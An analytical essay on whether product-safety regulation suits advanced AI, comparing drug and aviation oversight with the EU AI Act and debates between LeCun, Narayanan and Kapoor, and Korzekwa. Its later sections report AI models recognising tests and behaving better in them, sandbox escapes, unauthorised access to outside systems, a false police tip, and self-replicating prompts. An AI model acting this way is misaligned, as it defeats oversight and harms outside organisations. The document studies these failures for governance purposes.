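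Opponents raise the same objections as in the dispute over crops. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once extinction enters a calculation, almost any cost looks acceptable, although an outcome's severity reveals little about its probability. This is a fair criticism of treating extinction as an infinite loss, but it has less force against people who think the probability is high. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. If he is right, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify drastic measures without any special rule. But this is a personal estimate, and The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) points out that experts don't agree that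 extinction is likely. The editorial attributes recent incidents with rogue AI mostly to poor oversight and engineering, which known security practices can fix.

Restricting AI could also be dangerous. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that holding AI back might deprive people of help in developing vaccines rapidly or deflecting an asteroid. An AI system that designs vaccines may not need to be a superintelligence, though. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* adds that frightened governments may take emergency powers and keep them. A permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. These possibilities weaken the case for a blanket rule, but supporters of AI would have to estimate their probability too.

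"AI" is as broad a category as "GMO". A chatbot that gives one patient bad advice does local harm. The precautionary argument is much stronger for a system that could copy itself across the internet or that helps to build successors nobody understands. Repeated exposure also matters, because each new generation of models brings another chance of ruin. Suppose the first of five generations carries a 1% chance. If that chance stays the same for each generation, the total chance of ruin across all five is 4.9%. If safety research halves it each time, the total is 1.9%, but if growing capability doubles it each time, the total is 28%.

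Where harm could spread and be irreversible, governments have good reason to act before they have statistics, but that doesn't tell them how much to give up. Suppose that delaying a powerful AI system for a year would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, but would also postpone medical advances that would have saved a million lives. If the risk is 10%, the delay saves 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today, and is clearly worthwhile. If the risk is one in a million, the delay saves only 800 lives on average and isn't worthwhile.

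## How product safety regulation works, and the case for using it

Regulators allow most products onto the market without knowing every risk, because they expect to correct mistakes later. They set a safety standard, and the manufacturer tests the product against it. If the product passes, regulators approve or certify it, then watch for harm once people are using it. If it causes harm, regulators can order a recall and revise the standard for later products, and courts can make the manufacturer compensate the victims.

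### A painkiller and a fan blade

American drug regulation is a strict version of this cycle. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) describes how a company tests a new molecule on animals, checks for basic toxicity in healthy people, and then runs trials in patients to see whether the drug is safe and works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows the trials as they happen. The company then submits a large file of evidence, which the FDA uses to decide whether to allow sales. After approval, the FDA can demand more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

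The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial published the next year found at least four times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that the difference arose because the older drug protected the heart, and the label carried no clear warning until 2002. In 2004 another trial found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. Merck then withdrew Vioxx worldwide, after about 80 million people had taken it. The company later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale.

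Trials before approval are too small to reveal every danger. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and the company tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that none of them suffers liver failure is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If 10 million people take the drug after approval, it will cause liver failure in about 1,000 of them. Only monitoring after approval is likely to reveal the problem.

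Aviation regulators use a similar cycle for aircraft parts. To certify a jet engine in the United States, its maker must break off a fan blade at full speed and show that the casing contains the debris. The CFM56-7B, which powers many Boeing 737s, passed this test. On 17 April 2018, a blade with a fatigue crack broke off one of these engines during a Southwest Airlines flight. The impact tore apart the engine's outer cover, and a piece of the cover struck the plane beside a window. The window gave way, and one passenger died. Three days later, the Federal Aviation Administration told airlines to inspect the fan blades of every such engine with more than 30,000 flights within 20 days. Accident investigators later recommended that Boeing redesign the cover.

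A blade on the same type of engine had broken off in 2016 without killing anyone. The FAA proposed mandatory inspections in response, but had not finalized them when the passenger died.

### What the cycle assumes

Product safety regulation relies on five assumptions:

- Harm comes mainly after release, when many people use the product. (Richard Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, rejects this assumption for advanced AI.)
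- Tests predict how the product will behave in use.
- Failures are bounded and separate, so one does not cause the next.
- Somebody can find the faulty units and withdraw them.
- Lessons arrive in time to protect most of the people at risk.

The Vioxx and fan blade cases only roughly met these assumptions. The engine test missed a way for debris to reach the cabin, and in both cases regulators were slow to act on an early warning. As with the faulty brake part, the delays led to deaths but didn't make the problems harder to solve.

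AI products can violate the assumption that tests predict how well a product will work in use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who doesn't yet suspect it.

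Most harm comes after release, but regulators also act earlier. According to Carpenter, a company must register a drug with the FDA before studying it in people, and an aircraft maker needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype. Aviation also has rules on who may fly a plane, how to maintain it, where it can land and how passengers should behave, according to Lawfare. Product safety regulation therefore covers much more than the point of sale. The early controls mostly protect trial volunteers and test pilots, because a drug or aircraft that nobody else uses can't hurt many other people.

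### The EU AI Act as product law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the clearest attempt to apply this model to AI. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. Its most detailed requirements concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others help make sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to.

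A company that provides a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate and secure. If the company follows official technical standards, the law presumes it has met the requirements those standards cover. The company then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys. For most of the sensitive uses, the company checks its own system. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new check.

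A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single use to check, so the Act sets separate duties for the providers of these models. They must prepare technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models that could pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must assess and reduce these risks, test the model by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and protect it from theft.

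| Step | New drug in the US | High-risk AI system in the EU | Model with systemic risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Trials that the FDA follows | The company's own check, or an outside body's for some systems | The company's own evaluations |
| Permission to sell | FDA approval | The company's declaration and CE mark | None, but the company must notify the European Commission |
| Monitoring | Further trials and reports of side effects | The company's monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Reports of serious incidents |
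| Withdrawal | The FDA can remove the drug | National authorities can order a recall | The Commission can demand a recall |

The Act is therefore closer to the law on toys than to the law on drugs. It also largely exempts research and testing before release, although its duties for the most powerful models may apply to some internal use.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems would have started that month too, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned AI "nudification"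 apps from 2 December 2026. Because the part of the Act that most resembles product law has not yet taken effect, there is no evidence of how well it works.

A separate directive governs compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, just as they are for other defective products, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The monitoring step may already be too weak, and regulators can't order a recall or revise a standard in response to an incident they never hear about. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and warns that the duty to report such incidents has important limitations. It urges regulators to interpret the rules for general-purpose models in light of their purpose, so that similar incidents are reported. It also cites two other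 cases from 2026, one involving the software distribution service RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal.

In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Lawfare noted that no model had used that much computing power at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### LeCun's turbojets

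Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, argues in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024) that AI will become safe the same way jet engines did. A jetliner can fly halfway around the world on two engines that run at very high temperatures, sometimes for 20 hours. Engineers made this possible by refining the designs over decades, not by discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. Since a more reliable engine is also a better engine, safety was part of their ordinary work.

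LeCun expects the same of AI. He would build systems that pursue explicit objectives within guardrails, such as a rule to obey people unless that would hurt others. He thinks some guardrails will have unexpected results, and engineers will then fix those guardrails. He calls it "ridiculous" to think that getting the guardrails slightly wrong would kill everyone.

This argument depends on dangerous AI arriving gradually. In TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun rejects the scenario in which somebody switches on a superintelligence and it immediately takes over the world. He compares this to filling the first transatlantic jet with a thousand passengers without a test flight, which nobody would do. He also tells the Lex Fridman Podcast that breakthroughs spread too quickly for any developer to get far ahead. If a hostile government used AI to manipulate people, he says, those people's own AI assistants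 would be equally capable and would filter out its messages like spam.

LeCun trusts engineers to make these improvements more than he trusts regulators to require them. According to Gizmodo, he said that restricting AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he warned that regulating AI research and development could entrench the largest technology companies.

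LeCun still has "zero concerns" about human extinction, or about recent incidents with rogue AI, according to Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He says that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did exactly what people had asked, and he blames the "leaky" sandboxes that were supposed to contain them. At an event in Seoul on 12 October, he said that AI development is safer than building jets if it has proper safety standards, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no system will suddenly become powerful enough to rule humanity. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he predicts that machines will eventually match people in every field, but only after several conceptual breakthroughs, and that people will still tell them what to work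 on.

The history of aviation supports LeCun's claim that engineers can make a dangerous machine very safe without a complete theory. It gives less support to his case against early regulation, since engine makers break off fan blades in tests partly because the law requires it. According to an editor's note in TIME, thousands of passengers also died while the industry learned by trial and error.

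People could keep learning from those crashes because each one left nearly all of humanity alive. Suppose a new kind of machine has 100 hidden faults, and engineers find each one only after it causes an accident. If every accident kills 50 people, 5,000 die before the machine is safe. If one of the faults would kill everyone, and the faults appear in random order, engineers will on average have fixed only about half of the others when it appears. LeCun answers that gradual progress will expose such a fault in a milder form first. His argument therefore depends on weaker systems failing in the same ways as stronger ones, and on developers noticing and fixing those failures before they build the stronger ones.

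### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for relying on ordinary institutions. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world without requiring a new kind of government. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable.

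Their main argument distinguishes inventing new AI methods from developing products and from getting people and companies to adopt them. They think benefits and risks come mainly from AI in use, so a sudden advance in a laboratory doesn't cause a sudden change in society. After Edison opened his first power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

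Safety concerns slow adoption further. AlphaZero, an AI system for board games, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and its losses harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars drove in harder conditions and collected better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be equally careful with other important decisions. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and the robot broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the company would shut it down long before giving it control of anything important.

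Narayanan and Kapoor also expect regulation to restrain competition between developers. Companies have often cut corners on safety to get ahead, for example in meatpacking, mining and early aviation, until regulators made them bear the costs. The self-driving car company Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo and had a worse safety record. It fell behind, partly because regulators revoked its licence. They acknowledge that regulation has worked less well for social media, where it is very hard to show which harms the product caused.

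Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless oppose requiring developers to get a licence for powerful models. They think that neither risk assessment nor precaution before deployment suits AI, because the risks are so hard to identify in advance. They prefer *resilience*, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. Governments could require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and build early warning systems. They would rely on email filters and secure browsers to defend against AI-written phishing emails, since a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief.

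In their view, restricting powerful AI to a few companies would weaken resilience. The cost of training a given model keeps falling, so the restrictions would have to become more intrusive to remain effective. If most products depended on the same few models, a single flaw could affect all of them, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. This argument is good for self-reinforcing harm in particular, because if a worm can infect only half of the computers it reaches instead of all of them, its reproduction number halves, which may be enough to stop it.

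Some of these measures carry risks. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing models openly, partly to promote competition, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend supporting open release cautiously for now and being ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. They do not analyse military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended this position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They respond to a writer who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far but fears that AI could quickly become dangerous in many new areas. The writer wants "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the disadvantages of such measures and propose ways to improve resilience without them. They also discuss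 why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. This reluctance is a weakness in their proposal, because resilience measures can't protect people unless someone funds them.

In July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) said that Narayanan and Kapoor's framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but is not "losing sleep over it", and he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists an August essay on early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August may not contradict this, because much of a company's research consists of well-defined tasks. But METR's time horizons double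 about every 3.6 months, so findings that are four months old may be out of date.

The argument from slow adoption is strongest in medicine and transport, where regulators and customers demand proof of safety. It is weaker in software, where AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's code. AI research is largely software work, and developers can use a new model for it without waiting for customers or regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation would be harder if adoption moved faster than regulation. As of April 2025, they had seen no examples of this in high-stakes work, and they call the speed of adoption a key measure to watch.

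### Drug-style approval

Others want more control before release. In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, asked Congress for a regulator like the FDA to evaluate AI before large-scale deployment. Carpenter examines what this would involve. The FDA requires companies to run experiments and can refuse approval based on the results, whereas many licensing systems require only a fee or a form. Companies therefore run more tests than they otherwise would. Even profitable companies have good reason to cooperate, because their future profits depend on the FDA approving their next drugs.

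For the system to work, the regulator also has to know what the product is, who is responsible for it and when somebody is developing or testing it. The regulator has to see the results, and experts have to agree on how to interpret them. It helps if the number of companies is manageable, and if doctors and courts control how people use the product after approval.

The first difficulty with AI is defining the product. Too broad a definition gives inspectors so many models to examine that they may miss the dangerous ones, while too narrow a definition may let dangerous models avoid the need for approval. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is simple to apply, but it can miss a capable model trained with less computing power. Developers can also adapt an existing model cheaply, and it is unclear which adaptations should count as new products. If AI systems learn to build new models themselves,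 the number of products could grow very rapidly.

Drug trials are informative because thousands of patients take the same molecule, so statisticians can combine their results. This is harder for an AI model when each company uses a different version for a different purpose. Far more companies may also use a model than develop it, and some could modify it in ways that add risk.

A regulator also has to know what might go wrong. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are harmful events that can't happen together, then

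P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 and a fatal allergic reaction in two, and no patient suffers both, the combined risk is three in 10,000. This sum is useful only if the list of harms is nearly complete and somebody can estimate the probability of each. Carpenter notes that medicine took a century or more to meet these conditions for most drugs. Before AI regulators can think about probabilities, they may have to imagine harms that have never happened, a task he calls "speculative pathology".

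One possible reply is that testing AI is more like stress-testing a bank than running a drug trial, because testers deliberately look for ways to make a model fail and so don't need thousands of identical cases. But Carpenter knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a bank releases a product, and American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Harm from AI could also spread across borders, and developers could move to the countries with the weakest rules, so governments would need to agree on common rules even more than they do for drugs.

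In a January 2024 draft that he describes as preliminary, Carpenter leaves open the possibility of an approval system for AI. A drug-style system would be more practical if the cost of research left only a few companies at the frontier, or if governments developed standard tests for a defined set of models. He suggests that governments could try parts of the system without creating a full equivalent of the FDA, and thinks that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. But even a limited trial would require regulators to know who is building powerful models, and he asks whether they could detect unreported training runs, perhaps from the energy those runs use.

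## Where advanced AI does not fit the product model

Product safety regulation leaves developers fairly free until they want to release something. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that this is too late for advanced AI. In many of the proposals he had seen, a developer builds a system, someone evaluates it, and it is then either released or sent back for more work. In a US Department of Defense diagram, for example, formal evaluation starts only after the department has developed or acquired the system.

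Korzekwa objects that nobody can yet reliably tell whether a finished system is safe by examining or testing it, and that a system can do serious harm before its release. Both objections would hold even if no harm from AI were self-reinforcing. A model that passes its tests and then gives thousands of patients bad advice does additive harm, and so does a model that damages one company's servers during a test.

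A third argument is that recalls and lessons from accidents protect the public only if the harm stays limited while people respond. Unlike Korzekwa's objections, this argument depends on runaway growth, so it also needs evidence that AI could run away.

Korzekwa argues that product-style rules are inadequate on their own, but he thinks they may well belong in a wider approach, especially early on, while regulators are still learning. He warns against dismissing a proposal just because it looks like product safety. He also says that he is no expert on product regulation, may have misunderstood some proposals, and isn't sure what would work instead.

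### What a passed test shows

Korzekwa's examples of misleading tests come from much simpler systems than today's. A programmer evolved software to classify images, and it scored very well because it had learned to tell which database each image came from. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people rating it. A researcher tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment and removing the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stop copying themselves there.

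The digital organisms are the most worrying precedent, because more testing would not have caught them. Suppose one AI model in ten would be dangerous in use, and a test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous, and passing a second, independent test cuts that to about 0.1%. But if 80% of the dangerous models recognise tests and behave well in them, a model still has about an 8% chance of being dangerous whether it passes one test or a hundred.

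Language models can now often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the evaluation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing.

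Recognising a test also changes what models do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that models had begun to distinguish tests from real-world use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

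A model that recognises a test may still behave just as well elsewhere, and evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use. Tests are also more informative when a model fails them than when it passes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI tightened its security and monitoring in response. But a product regulator can approve a product only if tests can show that it is safe.

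Models can also act on real systems as if they were part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The cases are therefore better evidence that a test can itself be dangerous than of what Claude would do if told that the targets were real, for which they are only weak evidence.

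### Harm during development

In 2023 Korzekwa had to rely largely on analogies to argue that AI could do harm before release. He cited a game-playing program that exploited a bug to raise its score, and the Morris worm of 1988, which within 24 hours reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. The worm couldn't make high-level decisions, so he reasoned that an AI system might not need to be very capable to escape from a data centre.

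Developers reported real incidents in 2026. In the best known, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The agents were running without the usual guardrails because OpenAI meant them to stay in a sandbox, an isolated software environment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Chan and colleagues add that the agents were looking for private information.

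In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident in its tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the evaluation in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time.

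On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some of them on American government agencies' websites. Claude had worked around restrictions or submitted forms it should not have submitted, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip was flagged as spam and went no further.

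OpenAI's most recent case happened during training on 20 September, when a research model got around the limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It described the episode on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that document, says OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

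These incidents show that Korzekwa was right about timing. All involved people or organisations outside the developer, and none required a product release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) now describes risks as "emerging earlier, during AI development itself". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release them. Outside evaluators have been slower to adjust. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that they have mostly tested models from the outside and before release, although the risks also depend on how developers use the models internally.

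The incidents give less support to Korzekwa's explanation of why such harm would occur. He expects advanced AI to seek influence beyond its intended domain, and he cites a theoretical result that, in many environments, the best strategy for an agent that people can switch off involves gaining power. But Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. This is a safety problem, but a different one from a system trying to escape.

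A defender of product regulation could reasonably answer that regulators have separate rules for dangerous laboratories and test sites in other industries. Similar rules for AI would fix much of what went wrong in 2026. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the evaluations online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A competent inspector might have noticed. But rules for laboratories have to apply long before there is a product to approve, so a defender who proposes them accepts Korzekwa's point.

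### Harm that grows while people respond

All of these incidents were contained, and none became self-reinforcing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not set off break-ins by other systems, and the false police tip did not lead to more false tips. The only evidence from 2026 on whether AI can run away is therefore how long people took to notice or stop each incident.

The table shows what those delays would have meant if the systems involved had been able to copy themselves, though none of them did. The faster rate, roughly one doubling every two hours, is that of the Morris worm, which spread from one computer to about 6,000 in a day. The slower rate, one doubling a week, is arbitrary.

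| Incident | Delay | Copies if they doubled weekly | Copies at the Morris worm's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model, September | About 2.5 hours until staff stopped it | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police, July | 72 days until Anthropic found it | About 1,250 | As many as available computers allow |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6, January | About 30 weeks until Anthropic found it | About 1 billion, or fewer if computers run out | As many as available computers allow |

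When incidents are separate, delays like these are bad practice but not disastrous. The Philadelphia police called the two-month wait "unacceptable", but the tip did no more harm in September than in July.

A frontier model would have trouble copying itself at anything like the worm's pace, because it is an enormous file and needs expensive chips, which limit where it can run. A malicious instruction is much smaller, and in September OpenAI published research on "self-replicating" prompts, which cause an AI agent to repeat the instruction in its output and pass it on to other agents. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI produced these prompts only in simulations and saw no real-world effect. The American politician Andrew Yang had relayed a claim from an unnamed laboratory head that escaped agents might already have left such instructions online, but OpenAI has not confirmed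 it.

The simulations show that a prompt can spread between AI agents, but they don't show whether its reproduction number would be above 1 among the agents companies use. That depends on how often agents read each other's output, how many different models are in use, and how well filters work. Somebody could measure all three before an outbreak, though the values will change as companies connect more agents.

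Developers can also shorten their response times, and OpenAI has. In the September incident, its monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI's new system, Control Room, can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It refuses further requests on OpenAI's own computers, so it couldn't stop a copy of a model running elsewhere. It also can't undo anything the model has already done.

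Self-reinforcing harm can occur without copying. If AI research speeds up, a fault that takes two months to find could pass through more generations of models in that time.

### Correction or warning?

The events of 2026 can support either side of the argument about product regulation. On the optimistic reading, they show ordinary correction. Moderately capable systems did limited damage when they failed, and developers noticed and fixed what they could. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, before the longer list of restrictions in the autumn. AISI stopped its riskiest evaluations until it had tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and better-designed tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most evaluations have resumed. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. After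 discovering a fourth that the scan had missed, it widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another correction, a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to escape from a test environment. The company also reviewed recent tests run in its own sandbox software. It found configuration mistakes that models had used, but no case of a model breaking out to reach external resources it wasn't supposed to access.

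On the pessimistic reading, the corrections were inadequate even against systems much weaker than the ones developers plan to build. OpenAI spent August strengthening its research environments, but a model got out of one in September, even though its training already penalised that kind of behaviour. OpenAI then had AI agents look for weaknesses in the few connections it had kept, and they found some in almost every one. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents also found ways out of the virtual machines meant to isolate them. OpenAI has fixed these weaknesses too, but nobody knows how many remain.

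In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such counts are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about a fifth of AISI's runs, while Anthropic found only three incidents in 141,000 transcripts. Most of that gap probably reflects how the tests were set up and what each organisation counted, so neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour.

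The September incident supports the optimists more than it first appears to, because OpenAI considered it less severe than the July break-in and it was discovered within minutes. If later incidents keep getting milder and shorter while models get stronger, that will be good evidence that correction is keeping up with the models. One year's incidents are too few to establish a trend, especially since developers were looking much harder for incidents by the end of the year.

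Correction also takes money and time, and developers have to keep spending both. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its systems takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. A company under pressure from a rival could be tempted to monitor less, particularly after a few months without an incident.

### One chance or many?

Both readings reflect an older dispute about whether people will get to learn from their mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that the first AI system able to overpower humanity must be safe on the first attempt, because nobody would be able to fix it afterwards. Yann LeCun answers that engineers will make AI safe by refining it, as they did with jet engines.

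LeCun was already making a version of this case in 2016. He wrote on Facebook that an AI takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016), a former executive director of MIRI, objected that LeCun was arguing against a malevolent machine. He said people like him worried instead about a system whose goals are harmless in themselves but which does damage while pursuing them.

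He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a system optimising some variables will often push others to extreme values if its objective leaves them out. As a simple example, let x be a factory's output and y the clean water left in the river beside it, with x + y = 10. If the objective is to maximise x, the best solution is x = 10 and y = 0. This leaves the river dry, even though nobody asked for that and the system has no desire to harm anyone.

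Engineers often encounter this kind of mistake. They see the result, add y to the objective and run the system again. Russell's example therefore doesn't establish that there is only one chance unless the system can prevent the correction or the first run does permanent damage. Russell thought a highly capable system connected to the internet could have "an irreversible impact on humanity".

LeCun rejects both conditions. He told TIME that intelligence and the wish to dominate are unrelated, citing orangutans as smart animals with no desire to dominate anybody. On permanent damage, he again argues that capability will arrive gradually, so people will have corrected many weaker systems first.

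The reply about orangutans misses Russell's argument, which doesn't involve a wish to dominate. The reply about gradual progress is much stronger. The 2026 incidents fit it quite well, because they exposed weaknesses in containment while the consequences were still small. In 2023 Korzekwa feared that AI might learn to seek power and conceal its actions with relatively little warning, but there has now been a good deal of warning.

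But weaker systems may not reveal every dangerous fault in advance. Suppose a future system could have five different faults, any of which would be fatal, and each has a 90% chance of showing up earlier in a milder form. If these chances are independent, all five show up early only 59% of the time. If each chance is 99%, all five show up early 95% of the time.

Some faults may also become harder to see as systems improve. A model that can't tell a test from real use misbehaves in both, so developers can correct it. A more capable model might behave well whenever it suspected a test, so the problem would seem to disappear just as it became more dangerous. LeCun's gradual path would still give developers plenty of practice at correcting visible faults, but much less at correcting this one.

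## Rules for processes that can run away

A rule for a self-reinforcing process can aim to keep the process below its threshold, so that disturbances die out even if nobody notices them. If the process might cross the threshold anyway, people need to notice its growth early and stop it before it becomes too large to stop. If it doubles at a steady rate, the time they have is

time to act = doubling time × log₂(largest size they can stop ÷ size when they notice it).

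Suppose engineers can clean a computer worm off at most 800 machines, and the number of infected machines doubles every two hours. If they notice the worm when it has infected 100 machines, they have three doublings, or six hours, before it reaches that limit. Noticing it at 50 machines gives them two more hours.

Often nobody knows how large a process can grow before people can no longer stop it. In that case, it is prudent to be able to stop it within one doubling time. If the growth rate is rising, the doubling time shrinks, and a response that is fast enough one year may be too slow the next.

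### Reactors

In a nuclear reactor, uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, and these neutrons split more atoms. Engineers call the reproduction number of neutrons k. Unlike a health agency, a reactor operator can't keep k well below 1, because the reactor produces steady power only when k is exactly 1. To increase the power, the operator has to raise k slightly above 1.

This is safe because some neutrons arrive late. Most appear immediately, and a generation of these "prompt" neutrons lasts roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons were prompt, a k of 1.001 would multiply the power about 22,000 times in one second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from fragments that decay about 13 seconds later on average. With these delayed neutrons, power at a k of 1.001 takes about a minute to double, which gives people and machines time to react.

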